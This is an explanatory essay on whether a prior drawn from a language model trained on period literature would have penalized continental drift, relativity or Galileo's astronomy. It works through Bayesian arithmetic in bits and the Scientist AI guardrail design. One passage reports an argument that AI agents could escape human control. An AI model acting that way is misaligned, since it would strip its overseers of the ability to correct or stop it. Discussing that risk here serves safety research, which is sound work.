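# Would a prior learned from the literature of its time have penalized past scientific revolutions?

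## The question and how a text model supplies a prior

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. It can assign a probability to any sentence, so researchers have begun to use language models to estimate how likely scientific claims are to be true. Those estimates come from what people have written. Would a model trained only on the literature of a past period have disfavoured theories that later turned out to be right?

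In January 1912 the German geophysicist Alfred Wegener published a paper proposing that all the continents had once formed a single landmass, which he called Pangea. Physics Today's *Continental drift* (2016) lists the early evidence as the continents' complementary outlines and the similar geological formations on opposite sides of the oceans. Critics replied that nobody had observed a continent moving and that no known force could push one. A language model trained on everything printed by the end of 1925, and nothing later, would probably assign a low probability to the claim that the continents have moved. Would that have been a mistake, given what anyone knew in 1925? Could the findings of the next forty years have corrected it?

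### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The vocabulary for this comes from Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A theory's prior is its probability before the evidence in question counts. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The posterior is the theory's probability once the evidence has counted. With two rival theories, it is easiest to work in odds:

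posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the likelihood of the evidence under one theory divided by its likelihood under the other.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the prior odds of drift are 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. Then the same fossil reptile is found in Brazil and southern Africa. If the two coasts were once joined, the probability of such a find is 0.8. If the continents have never moved, the animal might still have crossed a land bridge that later vanished, but the probability of the find is only 0.1. The Bayes factor is 8, so the odds become 1 to 2 and the probability of drift rises to one third. A second, independent find of the same strength brings the odds to 4 to 1 in favour.

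The penalty on a theory, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the odds against it. Here the penalty starts at four bits, and each fossil lowers it by three.

### Three ways to read a prior off a text model

A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or fragments of words), each given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of this product is the sentence's surprisal.

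The product measures how likely the sentence is as a piece of text, which depends on its length and other features as well as its truth. If each word adds about three bits of surprisal, a ten-word sentence has 30 bits and a twelve-word sentence 36, so two extra words make a statement 64 times less probable without making it any less true. A common phrase such as "Good morning" is also more probable than a true statement about the Carboniferous. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explanatory essay from an AI safety organization, likewise distinguishes the probabilities a language model gives to tokens from the probability that the claim they spell out is true. Anyone who wants a text-trained prior, meaning a prior over theories derived from a language model's probabilities, therefore has to extract it rather than use the probabilities of sentences directly.

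The simplest method is to write two sentences that match in length and style, such as "the continents have moved apart" and "the continents have stayed in place", and take the difference in their surprisal. The matching removes much of the noise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises because people tend to write down what is in dispute and leave out what everyone takes for granted. A geologist attacking Wegener in 1925 had to state Wegener's claim, while few authors would have bothered to write that the continents had stayed in place. A paired comparison could favour drift for that reason alone.

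A second method puts the claim first, adds something like "this statement is", and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. If "true" gets 0.02 and "false" gets 0.06, the prior is 0.02/0.08, or one quarter. There is also a version that runs the other way. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, score the same claim twice, once after a phrase introducing a factual statement and once after a phrase introducing a non-factual one, and apply Bayes' rule in logarithmic form:

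log-odds of truth = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | non-factual) + log-odds of truth before reading the claim

Both terms score the same words, so errors from rare vocabulary or odd phrasing should largely cancel. If the errors in the two terms have the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, and the starting odds are right, then the calibration error (the typical gap between the probabilities given and the actual frequency of truth) is at most σ√(1−ρ)/(2√2), which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. The paper acknowledges that whether real errors correlate that well is an empirical question. It calls its result a posterior because it treats the wording of the claim as the evidence. For a theory that has not yet been tested by experiment, the same number can serve as the prior.

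Srey and colleagues tested these scores on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. One measure was the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In English, this was 0.73 for the surprisal of the bare statement, 0.62 for the probability of "true" on its own, 0.74 for "true" against "false", and 0.78 for the two-context contrast. The contrast was also the best calibrated on average across the languages. Text probabilities therefore contain some information about truth, though less than one might hope. But these statements had known answers, which present-day text mostly states correctly. Where the literature of the day was wrong, the word "true" after a sentence reflects what its writers called true, so good scores on settled facts are only weak evidence of how the method would have done in 1925.

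The third method is to ask a language model whether a hypothesis is true. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, used this method in a system that searches datasets for surprising findings and needs a prior for each hypothesis it tests. The system asks the model n times, counts the k "true" answers, and uses as its prior a Beta distribution (a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability) with a mean of (k+1)/(n+2). Three "true" answers out of 30 would give 4/32, or one in eight. The system then runs an analysis, shows the model the results, asks again and pools the two sets of answers. Pooling gives old answers as much weight as new ones, so even a near-complete reversal, from 3 "true" answers in 30 to 27 in 30, would give a pooled mean of exactly one half.

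*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-step scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". It also showed a problem with treating the prior as a fixed property of a model. In runs of 200 hypotheses, an average of about 85 results were surprising when the prompt left out earlier findings, even though they were available. When the prompt included the 25 most similar findings, the number of surprises fell by about 32. A 1925 model could likewise give quite different priors for continental drift depending on whether the question followed a page on fossils and coastlines.

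*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the general point that an experimenter observes a distribution over verbal responses to a particular prompt and must infer any degree of belief from it. Any figure for a text-trained prior therefore needs to come with the method and prompt wording used to obtain it.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The question matters in practice because of a proposal to build an AI whose main job is to weigh theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that AI agents, systems that pursue goals in the world, could escape human control, and proposes a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI. Its world model generates explanatory theories as statements in natural or formal language. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, each weighted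 by the theory's posterior probability. One intended use is as a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that another AI's action will do harm and block the action if the chance is too high. If an action is dangerous only according to a theory that most of the literature rejects, a penalty on unorthodox theories would lower the guardrail's estimate of harm.

The prior in this design falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory in some chosen language, so a theory that needs ten bits more than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. It is not a raw language-model probability, and it doesn't depend on how many professors accept the theory. But it does depend heavily on the choice of language, which the paper leaves open. Any language model defines a code in which the length of a statement is its surprisal, so if one used a 1925 model as the language, the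 brevity prior would be the raw text probability again. Even a more neutral language might penalize continental drift if its vocabulary came from the geology of 1925, with a short term for a sunken land bridge but none for a drifting continent, which would take a paragraph to describe. The paper's short-term plan is also to fine-tune an existing model to generate hypotheses, which would probably carry over some of that model's habits. Only the long-term plan involves training a system from scratch.

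Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further in keeping received opinion out of the prior. They ask for a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral", offer a brevity prior over causal models as an example, and require every causal model to start with a probability above zero. A step called contextualization labels each record in the training data as either a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a computation, a proven statement) or a communication act, which records only that a certain source said something. Published scientific theories count as communication acts. A 1925 geology textbook would enter the data as the fact that its author wrote that the continents are fixed, while the claim that they are fixed would remain a hypothesis. The Predictor, the component that outputs probabilities, is not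 initialized from a pre-trained language model.

This might have partly rescued Wegener's theory. The records include their author, venue and date so that the system can weight sources by reliability, and the agreement of reliable geologists would still have counted against drift. The paper's example of a claim that deserves a negligible posterior comes from the Flat Earth Society, because the claim does not cohere with the bulk of the data. A critic of Wegener could have sincerely said the same about drift in 1925. Consensus could also affect which claims are filed as facts. The paper's example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", and a pipeline built in 1500 might well have filed the opposite. Bengio and colleagues guard against this by filing most ordinary sources as communication acts, but they provide requirements for contextualization rather than a finished algorithm. They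 also accept that a bad prior can make the resulting posterior wrong, and their safety guarantee holds relative to that posterior, whether or not it is correct.

### Ranking and proposing

Everything so far concerns ranking, where someone states a theory and the system estimates its probability. Proposing a theory means coming up with it unprompted, and a system might do one well and the other badly.

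Scientist AI uses separate components to propose hypotheses and to score them. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this arrangement as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". In the 2026 design, the generator is the Explainer, which proposes hypotheses for the Predictor to score. Whenever a source asserts something, the Explainer must include the truth of that assertion among its candidates, so any theory that has appeared in print will be considered. If nobody has written a theory down, the Explainer has to generate it before a prior above zero can help. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes an earlier and much smaller system with the same split, in which a language model proposes concepts in plain English and a separate prior and likelihood then reweight them.

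The AI researcher Owain Evans makes a similar distinction in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, about models trained only on text from before a chosen date. For something like special relativity, he suggests measuring how improbable the text is under such a model and checking whether the model can fill in the blanks when given hints. Continental drift was already a ranking problem in 1925, since Wegener had first published the idea thirteen years earlier, but a model with a 1904 cutoff would have to propose relativity itself unless it was given Einstein's paper.

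Low probability affects a generator and a ranker differently. A generator that gives a theory a one-in-a-million chance will need about a million tries to produce it. A ranker can score the theory immediately, and evidence can then start to raise its probability.

### What it means to penalize a theory

In the mildest sense, a prior penalizes drift if it gives drift a lower probability than fixed continents, as the prior in the invented example did by four bits. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If most challengers to an established theory fail, a sensible prior gives a new challenger a lower probability than the established theory.

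A more serious complaint is that the prior is lower than the evidence of the day warranted. Suppose a careful judge with the same maps, fossils and rocks would have put the odds of drift at 1 to 4. Then two of the four bits were deserved and the other two were prejudice. Such a judge is hard to find, because anyone who sets odds for 1925 today knows that the continents did move. The fair odds also depend on the claim being judged. Wegener's hypothesis was wrong in many respects, as Scientific American notes in a history of his 1912 paper. Whole plates of the crust move, and the continents ride along with them. A low probability for everything in Wegener's book would have been right, but the same number is much harder to defend for the bare claim that the continents had moved.

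The most damaging prior would be one too low for later evidence to correct. A prior of exactly zero can never be corrected, because zero times any Bayes factor is still zero. Enough evidence will in principle overcome any prior above zero, and the size of the penalty determines how much is needed. But the same literature may also shape the model's likelihoods. If it taught the model that land bridges explain almost anything, the model might put the probability of the fossil under fixed continents at 0.4, instead of the 0.1 in the earlier example. Each find would then provide one bit of evidence for drift instead of three, and it would take four finds to reach even odds. A model could update correctly on figures like these and still consider drift unlikely for a very long time.

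This report applies these distinctions to three historical episodes. Continental drift had a public advocate from 1912, but, according to Scientific American's *Alfred Wegener and the Hypothesis of Continental Drift*, its validity went unrecognized until new evidence emerged in the 1960s. Over the nineteenth century, germ theory, the claim that living microorganisms cause infectious diseases, displaced explanations such as bad air. The special theory of relativity of 1905 and the general theory of 1915 replaced Newtonian ideas of space, time and gravity that physicists had used for more than two hundred years.

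## What a low prior costs in evidence

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log2(posterior odds) = log2(prior odds) + log2(Bayes factor)

Every observation then contributes a number of bits. If the observations are independent, meaning that under either theory the result of one doesn't change the probability of the next, their bits add.

Suppose the prior odds of a new theory are one to a million, a penalty of about 20 bits, and each observation is four times as probable under the new theory as under the established one, which supplies two bits. Ten such observations multiply the odds by 4^10, or 1,048,576, making the two theories about equally probable. Four more raise the odds to 268 to 1 in favour of the new theory. If the prior odds were one to a billion, reaching even odds would take only five more observations than it did at one to a million.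 The evidence required grows with the logarithm of the odds against the theory, so good independent observations can quickly overcome a very low prior.

Real evidence can be weaker than its reputation. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity implies, and general relativity accounts for the difference. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) cites a 1992 calculation by Jefferys and Berger that put the Bayes factor at about 30 to 1 in favour of general relativity. That is about 4.9 bits of evidence, a quarter of the roughly 20 bits needed to bring a theory with a one-in-a-million prior to even odds.

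### Observations that share a mistake

Instruments and reports can be wrong, which limits how much evidence they supply. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), a tutorial on Bayesian reasoning in forensics, gives an example in which a colleague draws a ball from a box and reports its colour, but may lie if a die comes up six. Seeing a white ball directly supplies about 3.7 bits of evidence about which box it came from, while the colleague's report of a white ball supplies 1.9. If a report is wrong with probability e whichever theory is true, its Bayes factor cannot exceed (1−e)/e. A single experiment can therefore supply 20 bits only if the chance that its result is wrong is below about one in a million. Ten weaker observations lose much less to possible error, provided that their errors are independent.

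Observations often aren't independent. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes cases where one hidden fault affects every observation. In one example, a witness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, so each identification has a Bayes factor of about 4. But in 1% of cases the police have run the line-up badly, and every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. On these figures the odds peak at about 15 to 1 after three witnesses and fall to 1.4 to 1 after ten, because so much agreement suggests a biased line-up. The ten witnesses together supply half a bit of evidence, compared with about 20 bits if they were independent.

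The one-in-a-million theory faces the same problem. Suppose it predicts each of ten observations with certainty, while the established theory gives each a probability of one quarter. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a shared error, such as a badly calibrated instrument, that would have produced all ten results whichever theory was true. The ten results then have a probability of just over 1% under the established theory, so they supply 6.6 bits of evidence instead of 20, and the odds are still 10,000 to 1 against the new theory. Another thousand observations from the same instrument would hardly change those odds.

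If such an error has probability f, the evidence can supply at most log2(1/f) bits, but this limit applies separately to each source of error. Three kinds of evidence with independent 1% chances of failure could supply 6.6 bits each, enough to bring the theory to even odds. A new kind of evidence can therefore do far more to overcome a low prior than more evidence of the same kind.

### A bound on the total loss

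The inference machine in Scientist AI is an example of a Bayesian mixture, which averages the theories' predictions instead of choosing one theory. Suppose a theory with prior weight w gives the whole run of data a probability P. The mixture's probability for the same data is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w × P. The sum is therefore at least w × P, and taking negative logarithms gives

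surprisal of the mixture ≤ surprisal of the theory + log2(1/w)

*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) bounds how much worse a mixture can predict than any one theory in a countable list. If a theory has a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture's total predictive loss exceeds that theory's by at most 20 bits, however long the data run. Over a thousand yes-or-no predictions, that averages at most 0.02 bits per prediction.

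The bound holds even if the theory is false, as long as the mixture includes it. Showing that the mixture's predictions approach the truth requires a stronger assumption, and Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* assumes that the true source of the data is among the candidates. If it is, and the class of candidates is discrete, a theorem of Ray Solomonoff's limits the total expected squared error to the natural logarithm of 1/w, as *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* explains. If the true source has a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 14.

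The same paper shows that a system doesn't get the mixture's guarantee if it always acts on its top-ranked theory instead of averaging over theories. It studies minimum description length, a method that predicts from the single theory giving the shortest combined description of itself and the data. That method's total loss can be exponentially larger than the mixture's, which here means on the order of a million instead of 14. Theories with a continuously adjustable quantity, such as the speed of a drifting continent, are also harder because the mixture has to learn the quantity as well. Its total loss then usually keeps growing, though only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

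The bound limits the total extra loss to 20 bits, but all of it can come from a single prediction. Suppose a disaster is impossible under the established theory, and only the one-in-a-million theory predicts it. The mixture then gives the disaster a probability of one in a million, so a guardrail of the kind proposed for Scientist AI would allow the action that leads to it. When the disaster happens, the mixture incurs the whole 20 bits on that one prediction.

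The largest assumption is that each theory's likelihoods are correct. Anyone can calculate them for a coin with a stated bias, but for a theory stated in prose, a language model would have to estimate them from what it has read. If it overestimated the probability of land bridges, for example, every fossil find would be weaker evidence for continental drift. An error can also reverse the evidence. If the true Bayes factor is 4 but the model estimates 0.9, every observation that supports the theory counts slightly against it. More data then make the result worse, because a systematic error in the likelihoods is repeated with every observation, while a bad prior enters the calculation only once. The mixture bound still holds, but for the model's distorted version of the theory, which predicts worse than the real one.

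The bound also assumes that the system updates by Bayes' rule. *AutoDiscovery* pools old and new answers in a way that doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold there.

### Rivals that predict the same data

If two theories make an observation equally probable, the Bayes factor is 1 and the observation supplies no bits of evidence. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) discusses Karl Popper's version of this point. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Seeing white swans in Raleigh doesn't change the odds between them. Popper's scientific example was Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which he thought were equally compatible with the evidence available in 1917. If Jefferys and Berger's Bayes factor of 30 to 1 is roughly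 right, this is a poor example, because Mercury's orbit already favored Einstein's theory.

If two theories agree about every possible observation, a penalty on one of them is permanent, because no evidence can favor it over the other. Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity came close to this. Such a penalty doesn't harm prediction, since the mixture gets the same forecasts from either theory. It would do harm later if the penalized theory was the one that would have led researchers to a better successor.

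### Anomalies and auxiliary assumptions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a theory in isolation. Deriving a prediction also takes auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the instrument or disturbing forces, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates this with two episodes involving the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier also tried to explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit with an unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist.

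Gershman reproduces a formula by the philosopher Michael Strevens for how much a theory suffers from such an anomaly. It assumes that the observation rules out the combination of theory and auxiliary and carries no other information. In odds, the formula reduces to

posterior odds of the theory = prior odds × (1 − probability of the auxiliary, given the theory)

If the auxiliary hypothesis has an even chance of being true, the anomaly halves the theory's odds, a loss of one bit, whatever the theory's prior. Gershman says that a strong prior makes a theory robust, which is right in terms of probability, since a theory at 90% falls to 82% while one at 50% falls to 33%. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, calls this sort of difference partly a psychological illusion caused by measuring belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

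Dorling's main example is an anomaly that barely lowered the probability of Newton's theory. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that the theory explained a gradual speeding-up of the Moon, and scientists took this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so that the same observations now contradicted the theory, but scientists treated the contradiction as a minor embarrassment. Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9, and gives 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter. He also assumes that only 2% of the probability given to Newton's rivals belonged to theories that predicted such a speeding-up. On these figures, the anomaly lowers Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897, a loss of 0.04 bits, and the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to about 0.003, a loss of nine bits. It would take some 470 independent anomalies of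 this kind for Newton's theory to lose 20 bits.

This result depends mostly on the 2%. Nearly all the serious rivals also failed to explain the Moon's motion, so the failure hardly counted against Newton's theory. If every rival had predicted a speeding-up, the same anomaly would have counted 1.3 bits against Newton's theory, about 30 times as much. Dorling's calculation suggests that an anomaly may count little against a theory until somebody states another theory that predicts it.

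Dorling concedes that a historian can only guess how scientists would have bet, but he also tried other values. With priors of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. Strevens raises a deeper objection in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). He argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution, and he offers a different Bayesian one. Blaming the auxiliary can also be reasonable by this calculation and still be wrong. Astronomers explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, much as they had explained Uranus's, but Mercury's planet did not exist.

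A text-trained prior takes the probabilities of auxiliary assumptions from the same literature as the probability of the theory. This could hurt a new theory twice, because defenders of the established theory have usually had decades to write about possible excuses for it. Defenders of a new theory are entitled to excuses too. The objection that no known force could push a continent refutes drift only if geologists already knew all the relevant forces. The objection should count one bit against drift if the model gives this assumption an even chance, and 6.6 bits if the model is 99% sure of it.

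### Theories that nobody has stated

No evidence can raise a theory's probability from a prior of zero, which is why the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed Cromwell's rule, that only logical falsehoods and logical truths should get probabilities of zero or one. The rule is hard to follow for theories that nobody has thought of. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) points out that no Bayesian can include every possible truth in a prior, even in principle. A standard Bayesian who starts with a fixed list of hypotheses gives any hypothesis formulated later a probability of zero forever.

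In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", without assigning it a probability. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking its prior from the catch-all's share of the probability. He worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares, until a new one had little chance of being accepted. In his work on unconceived alternatives, Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to take the catch-all seriously. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well as the ones they accepted.

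*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows what can go wrong without a catch-all hypothesis. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant, and all five test positive for Salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. The results therefore favour "careless" over "clean" by 3.2 million to 1, or almost 22 bits. But even in a careless kitchen, all five dishes would be infected only about three times in 10,000. The inspector then considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always read positive. With equal priors, the results make this 3,125 times as probable as "careless". Before she considered it, the evidence was strong enough to overcome a one-in-a-million prior for "careless", even though that hypothesis predicted the results poorly.

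Equal priors give the test-strip hypothesis a generously high starting probability. If contamination had started a million times less probable than carelessness, it would still have been about eight bits behind after the five dishes. Each further positive dish supplies 2.3 bits, so the inspector would have needed four more to put it ahead. The arithmetic from the start of this section applies again once somebody has stated the hypothesis and given it a prior above zero.

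However, the inspector had already counted the five dishes, and under Bayes' rule the same evidence can't be counted twice. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this as the problem of old evidence in 1980, since it seemed to imply that facts known in advance could never support a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose assigning the new hypothesis a prior retroactively, as if it had been on the list from the beginning, and then counting the old evidence for it. The ratios between the older hypotheses' probabilities don't change. The catch-all keeps an indefinite prior, which they think avoids Earman's worry about shrinking shares, but every probability then holds only on the supposition that the true hypothesis is among those already stated.

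Sterkenburg and de Heide found that the scheme also no longer guarantees that an agent will converge on the truth, even after the true hypothesis has been added. The agent can keep adding false hypotheses, each fitted to the data so far, that become more probable than the true one. Their repair gives a new hypothesis the same likelihood on past data as the agent's own earlier predictions, so that old evidence can't favor it. This restores a guarantee of convergence, but it would also have denied general relativity any credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had puzzled over long before 1915. Losing such evidence is a serious drawback in a field where decisive new observations take decades.

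A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including a statement of a theory that nobody has yet written, because the formula it uses to turn scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. This satisfies Cromwell's rule, but it doesn't help much when the theory needs new concepts. Suppose that explaining a concept takes 100 extra words, at three bits a word. If raw text probability were the prior, the theory would start 300 bits behind a rival that didn't need those words. At 6.6 bits for each separate kind of evidence, it would need more than 45 kinds to catch up.

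Most of this penalty disappears if someone else writes the explanation and puts it in the prompt. But the model still has to work out what the theory predicts, using a concept that appears nowhere in its training data, and any errors in doing so recur with every observation. Earman distinguished new theories that state an overlooked possibility within the existing space of possibilities from more radical ones that change the space. Continental drift is probably the milder kind, since a geologist in 1900 could have understood the claim at once. Curved spacetime is closer to the radical kind. Giving every string a positive probability helps much more with continental drift than with curved spacetime.

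### Priors based on description length

The main alternative to a text-trained prior is a brevity prior like the one in Scientist AI. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a version in which a hypothesis H has the prior 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies H. Any hypothesis that a program can express has a prior above zero, even if nobody has thought of it yet. When somebody states the hypothesis, it receives this prior, and the old evidence counts as if the hypothesis had been there from the start.

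This prior itself penalizes theories tailored to the data. If a hypothesis fits 50 bits of arbitrary data by listing them, its program has to contain the list, and the extra 50 bits of length cancel the gain in fit. The treatise mentions the epicycles (small circles added to the planets' orbits) that kept the Earth at the centre of ancient astronomy, each of which lengthens the program. Vulcan would have lengthened Newton's theory in the same way, since a program has to specify the planet's mass and orbit. A text-trained prior might barely penalize this addition, because "Vulcan" is one word and nineteenth-century astronomers used it often. The description-length prior therefore penalizes an established theory that survives by adding assumptions more than the text-trained prior does.

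No program can calculate K in general, so anyone using it has to approximate it. Its value also depends on the choice of language, as with Scientist AI's prior. Switching languages changes K by no more than the length of a translator between them, which hardly matters with unlimited data. But a translator may run to hundreds of bits, far more than the 20-bit penalty discussed here, so the choice between two reasonable languages could determine which of two theories has the higher prior. And nobody in 1925 could have written either the theory of fixed continents or the theory of drifting ones as a program, so comparing their lengths would have meant counting the geologists' own words.

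## Thought experiments about models trained in the past

In *Theory Is All You Need* (*Strategy Science*, December 2024), the management researchers Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything printed up to 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth orbits the Sun. They argue that such a model would dismiss a correct but unpopular theory as a delusion.

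### Galileo in 1633

Felin and Holweg argue that most of the astronomical writing in such a model's training text would have put the Earth at the centre, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to Sacrobosco's popular textbook, and that the works of Copernicus and his followers would have been a tiny share. They claim that a language model can judge truth only by frequency, so the probability it gives a claim depends on how often the training text repeats it. The model therefore couldn't distinguish a correct heresy from a real delusion, they argue. Their example of a delusion is the astrology of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose writings on the subject were popular among the educated. On their account, the model would sooner have endorsed Brahe's astrology than Galileo's astronomy, and it would have called Galileo's view delusional.

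They are probably right about what the model would have read, but that implies a smaller penalty than their conclusion suggests. Suppose that one astronomical text in a hundred put the Sun at the centre and that the model's odds matched this proportion. The penalty would be 6.6 bits, or ten bits if it were one text in a thousand. In the continental drift example, each fossil find supplied three bits, so three finds of that quality would have offset the first penalty and four the second. A model that copied frequencies would have given Galileo's view low odds, but evidence could still have raised them if the model was able to recognize evidence. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that a language model can't weigh anything except frequency.

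### Does probability follow repetition?

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a version of this claim by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect worked solutions. In some runs, the incorrect solutions all applied the same false rule. When correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, the models did not prefer the correct ones. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

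Random errors gave a different result. With four random wrong answers for every right one, a model that copied frequencies would assign the right answer a probability of 20%. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models assigned it 36%, because the wrong answers had no pattern that the models could learn.

Ptolemy's astronomy was much more like the consistent false rule, since generations of authors applied the same geometry and got compatible results. On this evidence, frequency matters most in the kind of case that Felin and Holweg describe. Astrology might have done worse than they suppose. If astrologers' forecasts contradicted one another and the chronicles of what happened, a model might have learned to give them little weight, though nobody has tested this. Krestnikov makes no claims about full-sized commercial models, and the training texts contained no arguments about which solutions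 were right, whereas the books of 1633 did. Galileo, for example, argues against Ptolemy at length in his *Dialogue*, printed in 1632.

Models can also learn to treat sources differently. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model on statements that each carried one of two random tags. Statements with one tag agreed with other material in the training data, while statements with the other contradicted it. They then trained the model on new statements, where only the tags indicated which were true. The model absorbed those with the reliable tag more fully, though the effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models trained with two invented news sources similarly learned to give the answers of whichever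 source the rest of the data supported.

In both experiments, though, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training data. In 1633 the geocentric textbooks agreed with most other books, so this kind of learned trust might have further lowered the probability the model gave Galileo's view. It would have raised that probability only if the model had learned to give extra weight to records of observations, such as planetary positions or what people saw through telescopes.

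Evidence in the prompt also influences models in both good and bad ways. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a claim more often when the prompt gives its source a better record of accuracy, which is roughly what a Bayesian would do. But *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that all the models it tested preferred repeated information, even when the repetition came from the same source, and that repetition could reverse their preference for credible sources. Telling the models to consider credibility reduced this bias.

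A majority may not be necessary either. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes how false statements that appear often enough can shift a model away from what it learned earlier, even if they don't dominate the data. A minority of Copernicans who kept publishing might have shifted a model in the same way.

It is harder to say whether a model could have worked out for itself that the observations favoured Galileo. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), language models can reason from facts in their training data but struggle when they have to chain several together. Inferring the layout of the planets from the appearance of Venus takes several steps, though the model would have had some help because Galileo had already written them down. In the one experiment with geocentric texts, *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning changed a model's language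 more than its stance.

### What the evidence of 1633 supported

Rejecting Galileo would have been a mistake only if the evidence of the time favoured him, and some of it did. He saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, which can't happen in Ptolemy's system because Venus is always closer to the Earth than the Sun is. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) describes his telescope observations as incompatible with Ptolemy's system and a natural consequence of a Sun-centred one.

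However, Tycho Brahe had proposed a third system, in which the planets orbit the Sun while the Sun orbits a stationary Earth. It predicts the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's system, so observing them gives a Bayes factor of 1 between the two. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should also appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody managed to measure this shift until 1838. Copernicans explained its absence by assuming, correctly, that the stars were extremely far away, but they couldn't yet show this. Galileo also argued, wrongly, that the Earth's motion causes the tides. In the Copernicans' favour, the best planetary tables of the day came from Johannes Kepler's Sun-centred theory.

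A careful judge in 1633 might have given Ptolemy's system a very low probability and divided most of the rest between Brahe's and Copernicus's. It would then have been defensible for a model to give Copernicus's system somewhat less than even odds, but classifying it as delusional, or ranking Ptolemy's system above Brahe's, would have gone against evidence in the model's training data.

Many human experts of the time reached the same verdict as the imagined model. A post on the Vatican Observatory's website compares the model's verdict with the phrase "foolish and absurd in philosophy", which the Inquisition's advisers had applied to the Sun-centred theory in 1616. The post is mostly a sympathetic summary of the paper, but it ends with a joke that the Inquisition put Galileo on trial because its AIs recommended it. The joke also works as an objection. Felin and Holweg offer the thought experiment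 as evidence that machine reasoning falls short of human reasoning, but educated people reached the same verdict without a machine. Felin and Holweg compare the model with Galileo, but an ordinary astronomer of 1633 would be a fairer comparison, because the model is trained on the whole literature and Galileo was not a typical reader of it.

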